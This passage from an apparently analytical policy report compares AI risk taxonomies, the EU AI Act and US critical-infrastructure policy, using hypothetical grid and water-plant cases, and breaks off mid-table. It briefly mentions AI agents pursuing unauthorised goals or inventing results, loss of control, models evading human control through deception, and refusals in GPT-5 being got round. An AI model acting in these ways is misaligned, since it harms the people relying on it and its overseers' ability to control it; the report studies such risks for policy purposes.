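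National security is also a measure of seriousness in neighboring categories. AI-enabled hacking counts when it creates a major national security risk, again with a threshold of 1 in 100,000. Misinformation counts when it becomes a major threat to national security or democratic institutions, with a threshold of 1 in 10,000. The residual category covers risks that have no category of their own, such as an arms race or a hospital failure that disables a government in wartime.

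Such a category makes sense in a law but is hard to test for. A developer can test whether its model knows how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, but not whether it poses a threat that nobody has described. A regulator would therefore have to either accept a general argument or refuse every application.

The table does not specify whether the limit of 1 in 100,000 applies per year, per model or per company. If it applies to each developer in each year, and 50 developers operate exactly at the limit for 20 years, the probability of at least one major threat is 1 − 0.99999^1000, or about 1 per cent. If a single limit covered the whole industry for all 20 years, the probability would be about a thousand times lower. Wasil and colleagues stress that the thresholds are only illustrations and do not rank the risks. A regulator who adopted one would first have to specify the period it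 covers.

### A blackout during a border crisis

A hypothetical case shows why the boundaries between these categories matter. Two neighbouring states have moved troops to a disputed border. In one of them, the grid operator uses a general-purpose AI model that has learned from ordinary winters to forecast electricity demand. This week, factories near the border have closed, and families who fled the area are heating school halls and spare rooms in the capital. The forecast accounts for the closed factories but not the extra heating, so it is too low.

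The operator trusts the forecast and starts too few power stations. On the coldest evening, demand exceeds supply, automatic switches disconnect one district after another to protect the equipment, and half the country loses power. The defence minister remembers that the neighbouring country's hackers have broken into the grid before. He blames them on the radio and puts the air force on alert.

The first harm is to critical infrastructure, and the second is to peace between the two states. AI is a faulty component here, and nobody intended the blackout. The minister may believe that he is responding to an attack. The damage spreads from the grid to hospitals and water pumps, and then to the other state through the minister's accusation.

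The table shows where the failure and the accusation would probably go in each scheme, including the two that have no category for security.

| Scheme | The failed forecast | The accusation and the alert |
|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | No clear home; 6.4, competitive dynamics, is the nearest |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 edition | Malfunctions | No clear home |
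| Uuk and colleagues | No clear home | Security |
| Puscas | Safety risks | Miscalculation, and escalation if fighting follows |
| Arda | No clear home | Geopolitical pressures, though none of its three risks fits |
| World Internet Conference | Critical System Risks | Catastrophic and existential risks, if strategic security is at stake |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Endogenous or application risks | Derivative risks |
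| Wasil and colleagues | Major national security threat, if the blackout is serious enough | Major national security threat |

The first two schemes leave out the accusation, and Uuk and colleagues leave out the blackout. Puscas covers both and explains how one leads to the other, which makes her scheme the most useful for the two foreign ministries. The World Internet Conference has the better heading for the grid operator, whose problem is the same whether or not troops are at the border. Without the border crisis, Puscas's scheme would cover only the faulty forecast.

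The MIT repository can still help an investigator who uses several of its entries together. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), an Australian charity's submission to a government consultation on cyber security, links AI-related cybersecurity risks to seven of the subdomains. Three of them describe stages of the blackout. The forecast was not robust (7.3), the operator relied on it too heavily (5.1), and the model's lack of transparency (7.4) would make it hard to show the minister that same night that no hacker had been involved. The lack of transparency matters most for peace, because if an explanation takes two weeks, fighting may already have begun.

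If the minister is right and the neighbour did tamper with the model's data, the World Internet Conference would still put the blackout under critical systems, but Puscas would move it from safety to cybersecurity, and the MIT team would move it from 7.3 to 2.2. If the neighbour had instead used AI to write code that attacked the power stations directly, the conference's scheme would also move the blackout, to misuse and crime, a category that fits poorly with an act by a foreign army. Users of schemes that depend more on intention have to wait longer to classify an incident, because they first need to know what was intended.

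Whether a taxonomy covers this case also depends on the kind of software. If an ordinary statistical program had made the bad forecast, the blackout would still have happened and the minister would still have blamed the neighbour. But the case would fall outside the International AI Safety Report and the taxonomy of Uuk and colleagues, which deal with general-purpose AI, and outside the two schemes that cover only highly capable systems.

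The blackout and the accusation between governments each need their own remedy, as with the hospitals and the two navies. Preparation for the accusation seems to be poor. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border information exchange and exercises were also among the most evident gaps. A taxonomy that puts the blackout and the accusation in separate categories gives neither the operator nor the diplomats much reason to close these gaps.

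### What a security label can push aside

The choice of category affects where people look for a risk. When a government puts the word "security" in an institution's name, that choice may also affect which risks get staff and money. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to Good Ancestors' summary of the announcement, the stated reason was a stronger focus on AI safety for national security.

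A critic of the change could point to harms that fall outside that focus. For example, a hiring program that rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity does not endanger the state, even if it rejects many people. An institute for "safety" could treat the program as part of its job without much argument, but an institute for "security" would first have to justify studying it, and a manager with a limited budget may not want to do that.

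Expert opinion gives this critic some support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on the MIT survey of 272 experts, also reports how likely the participants thought each of the 24 risks was to end in catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. They gave 18 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of doing so if business continued as usual. If governments and companies took pragmatic measures, five risks remained above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation.

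Only the first two risks clearly fall within a security institute's work. The experts also judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to these risks. Some of the estimates look very high. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes three rounds of questions, a method meant to make a group's judgement more considered, though it does not guarantee that it is correct. Even so, people who take catastrophe seriously do not all expect it to come from the areas a security agency would examine.

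*Affirmative safety* shows how a scheme can give some risks priority over others without anyone arguing for it. Its example thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for a major national security threat and 1 in 10,000 for widespread bias and discrimination, so a developer could run ten times the risk of widespread bias and discrimination. The disclaimer that these numbers are not a ranking is fair, but an official who copied the table into a regulation would still be ranking the risks.

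The other worry is that secrecy can protect a bad assessment from criticism. Security agencies have good reasons to hide some of what they know, since a detailed account of how a model helped somebody attack a grid could help the next attacker. Secrecy would matter less if governments could check AI companies' claims themselves, because officials could then catch false claims that outsiders cannot see. Many specialists doubt that the US government can do this. Cybersecurity Dive reports on a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) of 111 people from several national security fields. Respondents complained of too little investment in testing and the lack of an independent evaluation process. They also worried that officials depend so heavily on the industry's expertise that the industry could capture its regulators.

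Supporters of the "security" label can answer the charge of secrecy by pointing to what the British institute has published since it changed its name. It published an analysis of how AI could enable future crimes. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release, quotes the institute's finding that several techniques could get round the refusals built into OpenAI's model GPT-5. The institute has also published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic. A company would be unlikely to publicise all of this itself.

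The same publications are a weaker answer to the charge about attention, because they are all about crime, misuse or hacking. The reply has to be that institutions specialise. A body that is good at testing whether a model can break into a network need not also be the best judge of a hiring program, which an employment or data protection regulator may understand better. This is persuasive where such a regulator exists and has the staff to act, but otherwise there is no one to investigate discrimination by the program.

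The objection is therefore stronger against an institution than against a category. Uuk and colleagues list Discrimination and Fundamental rights alongside Security in alphabetical order, and including one takes nothing away from the others. An institution has a limited budget, so money it spends on security is not available for other harms. A government that wants the benefits of a security institute could meet most of the objection by naming, at the same time, who will deal with the harms the institute leaves out.

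Labelling a risk as a matter of national security can also weaken control over it, because lawmakers may consider the subject too sensitive to regulate even when they recognise its importance. Arda, for example, counts the AI Act's exclusion of systems designed exclusively for military purposes among the law's gaps.

### The Australian case for calling them security risks

Some campaigners in Australia have argued for the label because, they say, nobody is otherwise responsible for these risks. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, called for a pause on new rules for high-risk AI until the government had worked out which risks existing regulators could handle. Good Ancestors ran a survey to answer that question. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), published in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy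 Institute (ASPI), presents the results to a security audience.

Sixty-four people took part, with expertise in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. They worked at universities, law firms and AI companies, among other places. The organisers adapted the method of Britain's national risk assessment, in which participants judge defined scenarios for likelihood and impact, and asked about five threats from general-purpose AI:

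- an agent that does its task badly and causes harm through errors or invented results
- an agent that competently pursues a goal its user did not authorise
- misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards
- access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons
- loss of control over a model by the laboratory that made it.

For each threat, the participants judged whether current government measures were adequate. They also estimated how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than 20 million Australian dollars in costs) in Australia within five years. They then rated how severe the harm would be if it occurred, on a scale of "limited", "moderate", "significant", "severe" and "catastrophic" (more than 1,000 deaths or more than 20 billion dollars in costs). Good Ancestors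 reports the share of experts who chose the more worrying answers.

| Threat | Current measures are inadequate | At least moderate harm is likely (55% or more) | Harm would be significant or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| Open-weight misuse | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% |
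| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The percentages are shares of experts, not probabilities. The 33 per cent in the fourth row means that a third of the experts thought moderate harm from dangerous capabilities was likely. The Strategist gives the group's estimate of the probability itself as 40 to 50 per cent, with a severity of 201 to 1,000 deaths or 2 to 20 billion dollars a year. For loss of control, the estimate was 10 to 20 per cent. This is the chance of at least moderate harm, not the chance of a thousand deaths, although more than half the experts expected loss of control to be catastrophic if it caused harm.

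Experts rated different threats as most likely and most severe. They ranked unreliable agents first for likelihood and near the bottom for severity, and loss of control was the reverse. Their top priority was access to dangerous capabilities. It ranked fourth of the five threats for likelihood, but more experts expected significant harm or worse from it than from any other threat.

Australia had no national risk assessment, so the article uses the British one as a benchmark. By that measure, loss of control resembles a pandemic in likelihood and consequence. The other threats are close to attacks on critical infrastructure or large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and all five exceed terrorist attacks on public transport. The comparison is rough because it sets the opinions of 64 people about Australia against another country's official assessment, and because there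 is far more evidence about attacks on public transport than about AI systems that escape human control.

The results also call for caution because the organisers chose the threats and were campaigning for an Australian AI Act before and after the survey. People who agree to spend time on such a survey are probably more worried than those who decline. The survey is also not fully independent of other work on AI risk, since Alexander Saeri, one of the main authors of the MIT repository, contributed to the Australian report. Still, the near-unanimity about inadequate measures is hard to dismiss, because the figure was at least 78 per cent for every threat and the respondents included lawyers and policy specialists.

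Each of these five threats is defined by what an AI system or its user does, not by harm to a state, and the MIT team could classify most of them without difficulty. The article treats them as matters of national security because, it argues, no one is responsible for general-purpose AI, whereas Australia's medical regulator can handle AI in medical devices and its aviation regulator can handle AI in aircraft. It also argues that dealing with unlikely but potentially catastrophic events is the job of the national security community.

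This is close to the residual category in *Affirmative safety*, but it also makes an institution responsible for risks that otherwise have none, which is useful. But it suits some of the five threats better than others. The experts thought moderate harm from unreliable agents was likely, and about half of them expected it to stay below "significant". A consumer regulator would be more useful than an intelligence service to a business that loses money because its agent invented a test result.

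The wording also shifted with the audience. Good Ancestors recommended an Australian "AI Safety Institute" in its August 2025 submission. Less than two weeks later, the recommendation in ASPI's publication was for an "AI security and safety institute". The proposed work is nearly the same, but a defence reader may well have been more willing to pay for the second.

One proposal in the article, which would not depend on the name, is to extend Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act to all AI infrastructure. The Act covered AI infrastructure only when it served the government or other critical infrastructure. The article also calls for rules for AI developers, since many of these threats begin with them. An infrastructure law could require the owner of a data centre in Sydney to protect it from intruders, but it would do little about a model that somebody trained abroad, published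 with open weights and can no longer recall.

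## EU law: critical infrastructure is regulated, national security is excluded

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, imposes duties on companies that supply or use certain AI systems in critical infrastructure, but it does not cover AI sold or used only for national security. Most of the duties fall on a system's provider, usually the company that develops and sells it, and fewer fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

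### What Article 2(3) excludes

Article 2(3) leaves national security to the member states. It also excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, the Act can cover some uses of a program and not others.

Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, covers systems with both military and civilian uses. A provider that sells a system for both purposes must comply with the Act. If an army buys a civilian product and uses it for defence, the Act does not apply to that use, whether or not the army modifies the product. A military system comes under the Act if someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, and that user must ensure that it complies.

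### A long list of infrastructure and a short one

Article 3 of the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from Directive 2022/2557, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The directive defines this as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an essential service. A service is essential if it is crucial to vital societal functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. The directive covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial markets, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food.

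The list that triggers most of the duties is much shorter. Annex III names the uses of AI that count as high-risk, and its point 2 covers only "safety components" in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The hospitals that lost their AI supplier meet the definition of critical infrastructure but do not fall under point 2. Their software for sorting incoming patients would probably still be high-risk, because another entry in Annex III covers emergency triage. The software that schedules operations probably would not be, even though the hospitals stop without it.

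Recital 55 justifies the infrastructure class by the danger to life and health "at large scale" and the disruption of ordinary social and economic life. It then narrows the class by defining safety components as those that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or people and property, but are not necessary for the system to function. Examples are a water pressure monitor and a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. Components used only for cybersecurity do not qualify.

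The AI Act thus treats an AI fire alarm in a data centre as high-risk, but not an AI tool that looks for hostile intruders on a power company's network. A security service would probably worry more about the intruder-detection tool. Other EU law narrows the gap by requiring operators of essential services to manage cyber risks, but the AI Act's rules on testing and documenting high-risk systems do not apply to that tool.

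In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a further limit in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a system would be high-risk under point 2 only if its deployer is a "critical entity", an organisation that a government has designated under the resilience directive. The same software at a smaller, undesignated water company would fall outside point 2. Deployers would not have to tell providers that they are designated, though they could ask for a compliant product in their purchasing documents. A provider might therefore not know whether its product is high-risk until a customer asks for compliance documents.

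### When a disruption counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
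- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition uses the long list of sectors, so a disruption in health care or banking can count as a serious incident. The provider of a high-risk system must report an infrastructure disruption within two days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents.

A disruption must be irreversible as well as serious for the short deadline to apply, so the deadline applies less often than it seems to. If a faulty AI system blacks out half a country and engineers restore power by morning, the disruption is serious but hard to call irreversible. If a patient on a home ventilator dies because of the blackout, the death makes it a serious incident, and the provider has ten days to report it. The Act also does not give the defence minister in the border crisis a right to learn the cause of the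 blackout that same night.

### From systemic risk to the Code of Practice

The Act applies the concept of systemic risk to the most capable general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk that is specific to these models' high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the number of users the models reach or their effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies and users that build on a model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

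Recital 110, which guided Uuk and colleagues, lists the examples of infrastructure harm mentioned earlier, along with a model's capacity to control physical systems. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not impose duties. Recital 110 identifies infrastructure as a concern but does not specify what developers should test.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns these examples into a procedure. It is the safety chapter of a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, and it applies only to models with systemic risk, not to systems that others build from them. Developers that do not sign it have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects such developers to test and secure their models.

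Every signatory must assess the four systemic risks that Chin counted in the Code. One of them, cyber offence, expressly includes large-scale, sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure. Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from five broad types that match the Act's definition. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, lists major accidents and threats to critical sectors among the examples of these other risks. Each signatory then decides whether each risk it finds is systemic for its own model.

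Every signatory must therefore assess infrastructure disruption caused by a cyberattack that a model makes possible, but signatories consider accidental disruption case by case.

Infrastructure accidents may often fall outside the EU definition of systemic risk, because a systemic risk has to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Suppose a fire at a developer's data centre cuts off a model on which forty hospitals rely. A much weaker model in the same building would have failed too. The developer could reasonably conclude that the danger comes from the hospitals' dependence on the model, not from the model's capabilities, and leave it out of its list of systemic risks. The same outage would be a systemic risk under the broader definition in the 2025 International AI Safety Report.

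### Three uses of AI around one power grid

The table applies the four questions and two legal questions to three uses of AI. In the first two cases, the software fails by accident.

| Question | AI that balances the public grid | The same software, bought only for a military base | A general-purpose model that an attacker uses against the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the event harm? | Electricity supply | The base's power, and so the country's defence | Electricity supply, and peace if a state is behind the attack |
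| What part does AI play? | Faulty component | Faulty component | Weapon |
| Who intended the harm? | Nobody | Nobody | The attacker |
| How far does the harm spread? | To everyone on the grid | To the base, and further if it is connected to the public grid | To everyone on the grid, and to other targets of the same method |
| Who has duties under the AI Act? | Provider and deployer, if the software is a safety component | Nobody, for this use | The model's developer |
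| From when? | 2 December 2027 | Never | 2 August 2025 for new models |

#### The public grid

Balancing a grid means continuously matching generation to consumption. An AI system can forecast mismatches for a human controller, or send commands to power stations and batteries to change their output.

Under the European Commission's draft, the forecasting system in the border-crisis blackout would not be classed as high-risk, so nobody would have had high-risk duties for its forecast. One system the draft excludes from that class is a supervised system that forecasts imbalances, for instance at 15-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead the operator and the electricity market, affect grid stability and disturb supply, but it finds no direct link between the system and the harm. The draft also excludes demand forecasting where the core safety functions are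 handled separately. This was the case in the blackout, where separate protective switches worked as designed.

Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. The class includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdowns, but not one that detects them for a human operator to check. The Commission also excludes a system that warns the control room of coming outages, because a false warning does not cause an outage. This overlooks the risk of a missed warning, which the Commission treats as a reason to include a system that detects heavy loads on weak bridges, since a bridge could collapse without anyone expecting it.

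None of the electricity examples covers a system that issues control commands itself. The closest comparison is a system that adjusts traffic lights according to the traffic, which the Commission counts as high-risk. Recital 55 suggests the opposite for grid control, because it describes a safety component as something the infrastructure can function without, and a grid can't function without balancing. Read strictly, the recital would cover an AI alarm on the grid but not an AI system that runs the grid.

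In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, in a way that probably favours inclusion. Under the new Article 6(1a), systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as performance optimisation or automation are not safety components. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component regardless. A system that could black out homes and hospitals by issuing a wrong order surely meets that description. Read literally, Article 6(1b) might even bring the forecasts back into the high-risk class, although the EU's stated aim was to stop that class from spreading too far.

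The Commission will have to fit its guidelines to this wording. It published the drafts two months before the amendment, and its *Critical Infrastructure* guidance still listed them as drafts in September 2026. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, predicts a final version by the end of the year. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that even the final guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

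If the balancing software is high-risk, its provider must:

- manage its risks throughout its life and control the quality of its training data
- document how it works and build in automatic logs
- design it so that people can oversee it and step in
- make it accurate, robust and secure, including against somebody who corrupts its data
- assess whether it meets these requirements before selling it, and report serious incidents afterwards.

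The grid operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the software, keep the logs and tell the provider about serious incidents. Some other deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, but the Act exempts infrastructure systems from that step. National authorities supervise all this. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, has exclusive power over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but not over infrastructure systems.

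The Omnibus, which delayed these duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules for grids would have begun to apply. The EU said the delay was needed because both the technical standards and the national authorities were late.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
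| High-risk AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| New general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |

The exception for older systems may matter more than the sixteen months. A high-risk system on the market before December 2027 stays outside the rules until its design is significantly changed. Under the Omnibus, the exception covers a type and model of system, not each copy. A provider that sells one copy of its balancing software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling identical copies for years without meeting the new requirements. Grid equipment tends to stay in service for a long time, so some of the least tested software could also be the last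 to come under the Act. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design never changes, but privately owned grid companies have no such deadline.

#### The military base

If a defence ministry buys the same balancing software for a base with its own generators, Article 2(3) excludes that use, so the ministry has none of a deployer's duties. The provider must still comply for the civilian version, which benefits the soldiers if they receive an identical product. If the provider writes a version exclusively for the armed forces, the Act does not require it to test that version.

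Suppose a storm then cuts off the nearest town, and the base supplies it with power for a week. Under Recital 24, this temporary civilian use brings the software under the Act, and the ministry should make sure it complies. No official could assess compliance during the outage. Under the Commission's draft, the ministry would not have to, because the resilience directive does not apply to public bodies that work in defence, and the base is therefore unlikely to be a designated critical entity.

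It is also unclear whether the exclusion for military uses covers general-purpose models, because it refers to "AI systems", whereas the duties on systemic risk concern models. A developer that sells one model to both hospitals and an army clearly keeps its duties for that model. A model trained only for an army is probably exempt, because the same article protects national competence in general, but the text does not say so explicitly.

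#### The attack

In the third case, an attacker uses a general-purpose model to find a flaw in the grid's control software and write the code to exploit it. This is already a crime in every member state, and the AI Act adds nothing useful to that. The relevant duties under the Act are those of the model's developer, because the grid operator did not use the model.

If the model carries systemic risk, the developer must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties. According to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories of the Code give the AI Office a report on the model's risks before placing the model on the market, and they report a serious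 and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

The reporting duty helps only if the developer learns of the attack. A company that runs the model on its own servers may be able to trace the attacker's requests, but one that published the model's weights has no record of them and may first hear of the attack on the news. The duty to assess cyber risk before release is more useful for models with published weights, because it applies while the developer can still decide not to publish. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking these rules only since 2 August 2026, so there has been very little time to see whether it will.

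This part of the Act does more for national security than Article 2(3) might suggest. The exclusion covers a member state's own military uses of AI, but civilian developers must still consider what a hostile state could do with their products. A foreign intelligence service can attack a grid with a commercial model as easily as a gang can, and the developer must assess the danger in either case.

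### Should the exclusion be so wide?

The legal argument for the exclusion comes from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The EU has only the powers its members have given it, and it passed the AI Act mainly under its power to regulate the internal market. A law that sets conditions for selling products is poorly suited to deciding how an army may fight. Recital 24 describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military uses, and cites the special operational needs of national security work. There is also a practical reason for the exclusion, since a register of a country's military AI would be valuable to its enemies.

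Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the wording of the Act's exclusion conflicts with the Court of Justice's case law. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about the retention of communications data, the Court limited the national security exception to activities that governments carry out themselves, without involving private companies. Where a government imposes obligations on companies in a field that EU law touches, EU law applies and the Court can review the measure. The AI Act instead excludes national security uses regardless of the type of entity carrying them out, so the exclusion applies to private contractors as fully as to ministries.

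The objection is serious because governments buy most of their AI from companies. But the analogy is imperfect, because the case was about companies that the state compelled to keep their customers' data, whereas a firm that sells balancing software to an air base chooses to do so. The precedent fits much better where an intelligence service makes a telecoms company run AI on its customers' messages. A future ruling could bring such uses back under the Act while leaving the air base's software outside it.

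Vogiatzoglou also notes that national security, which is outside the Act, is hard to separate from public security, which is inside it. Protecting a power station from sabotage is plausibly both. The Act applies if the police use an AI system to watch the perimeter, but the government can claim the exclusion if the domestic intelligence service runs the same system. The government therefore has a reason to give the intelligence service a system that would be hard to bring into compliance.

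If the balancing software fails at the base, the Act does not require the ministry to report it, and civilian operators running the same code may not learn of the fault until it affects them. If the ministry tells the provider about a defect that breaks the rules, the provider must correct the civilian product, but secrecy may prevent the ministry from doing so. Member states could close most of this gap in oversight without changing the treaty by requiring their armed forces to pass on faults in shared software confidentially. The Act does not oblige them to, and a ministry that has discovered how to switch off a widely used control system may have reasons to keep the fault secret.

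## US policy: AI as weapon, as target and as faulty component

The EU's AI Act excludes national security, but the US definition of critical infrastructure lists it first. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on "security, national economic security, national public health or safety", or any combination of these.

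The list of critical infrastructure sectors comes from a 2013 presidential directive rather than the statute. A 2024 presidential memorandum kept the same 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industry, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government services, health care, information technology, nuclear sites, transport, and water.

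Each sector has a lead federal agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for water. The list of sectors is longer than the EU's and includes arms manufacturers, but being on it creates few duties. A water company's duties depend on separate laws. In 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity when they inspect water systems. Three states, backed by water associations, challenged this in court, and the agency withdrew the instruction within the year.

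### Three dangers at one water plant

In April 2024, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued guidelines for infrastructure owners that sorted the risks AI poses to these sectors into three groups, and it used the same groups in a framework that November. Breaking Agent's *DHS issues cross-sector AI roles framework for critical infrastructure*, a short news item, lists them as attacks that use AI as a weapon, attacks on AI systems, and failures of AI design and implementation.

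Suppose a treatment plant takes water from a river and uses an AI model to set the chlorine dose. A criminal who knows little about water treatment asks a language model to explain the manual for the plant's controller, write a convincing email from the maintenance contractor, and write code that cuts the chlorine once an engineer opens the email's attachment. This is an attack using AI, and it would work just as well if the plant used no AI itself.

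In an attack on the AI system, an intruder alters the water-quality readings that go into the dosing model so that they show a clean river. The model then lowers the dose, as its designers intended it to do when the water is clean.

A design failure can occur without an intruder. The developer trained the model on data from three ordinary years. Then a wildfire burns the hills upstream, and the next storm washes ash and soil into the river. The training data included no water like this, and the model recommends too little chlorine. The operator accepts the recommendation because they have seen the model get the dose right every day for a year.

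| Question | Attack using AI | Attack on the AI system | Failure of design or implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the event harm? | The town's water supply | The town's water supply | The town's water supply |
| What part does AI play? | Weapon | Target, then faulty component | Faulty component |
| Who intended the harm? | The attacker | The attacker | Nobody |
| How far does the harm spread? | To other plants with the same controller | To other plants whose data the intruder can reach | To other plants that use the model in conditions it was not trained for |

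DHS first identifies what is at risk, then sorts the risks by mechanism. This avoids the main difficulty with the MIT repository, where someone looking for dangers to a water supply has to search several subdomains. Attacks that use AI call for staff training and network security, attacks on AI systems call for checks on the data, and faulty AI calls for testing in unusual conditions. A separate chlorine sensor that can stop the pumps without going through the AI would help in all three cases.

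The scheme does not cover rivalry between states over AI. A race between two states does not damage any particular piece of infrastructure unless it leads to war.

### The November 2024 framework and what is left of it

DHS and an advisory board on AI safety then divided the work of preventing such failures. Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes a separate role for each group in the AI supply chain. The framework gave them these main tasks:

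- Cloud and computing providers should vet their suppliers, control access to their systems, protect their data centres and watch for suspicious activity.
- AI developers should build in security from the start, test their models for dangerous capabilities and likely failures, and seek independent assessment of models that pose a heightened risk to infrastructure.
- Infrastructure owners and operators should secure the systems they deploy, protect customers' data, tell the public how they use AI and monitor how well it works.
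- Civil society, including universities and consumer groups, should contribute research and help to develop standards.
- Governments should use AI responsibly themselves and support standards and research.

The division makes sense because neither the developer nor the water plant's operator has all the relevant knowledge. The developer knows which river conditions are in the training data, and the operator knows that the hills have burned. Unless they tell each other, neither has much reason to expect a bad dose. The framework encouraged such exchanges, but no one was responsible for making sure they happened.

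Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted DHS roles and responsibilities framework for Artificial Intelligence in critical infrastructure* describes the framework's guidelines as voluntary. *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (WaterISAC, 2024), a notice from the water sector's information-sharing body, told utilities that DHS intended the framework to be a "living document", revised over time. Within days of the framework's publication, *New Framework to Address AI Implementation in Critical Infrastructure* (Silva, 2024) reported concerns that it could change.

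The framework drew partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as the law firm Alston & Bird noted. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, but DHS does not appear to have formally withdrawn the framework. It was never legally binding, so utilities are still free to follow or ignore it. The statutory definition and sector regulations remain in force, but few of those regulations were written with AI in mind.

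### From sectors to models

Biden's order also began a different approach, regulating the most capable models wherever they might end up. AGORA, a database of AI policies, now marks the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The order's central concept was the "dual-use foundation model", a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The wording closely follows the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure.

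The order's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Until the government set a more precise test, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The US threshold was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers also had to report how they protected a model from theft and how it performed in safety tests.

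There is good reason to regulate the model as well as the plant. A model that can find flaws in pump controllers can probably also find them in hospital equipment and banking software, and the EPA has no authority over hospitals or banks. But rules for such models would not cover the dosing model, which is far too small to qualify and can still make a town's residents ill.

Trump adopted a narrower form of the model-based approach in June 2026. State-backed groups had already used commercial models in intrusions, and Cybersecurity Dive reported alarm about models that could find software vulnerabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, replaces the category of "dual-use foundation model" with "covered frontier model".

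The order does not define this term. Section 3(a) directs several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" to assess AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, and to determine the threshold at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

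| | Dual-use foundation model (2023) | Covered frontier model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
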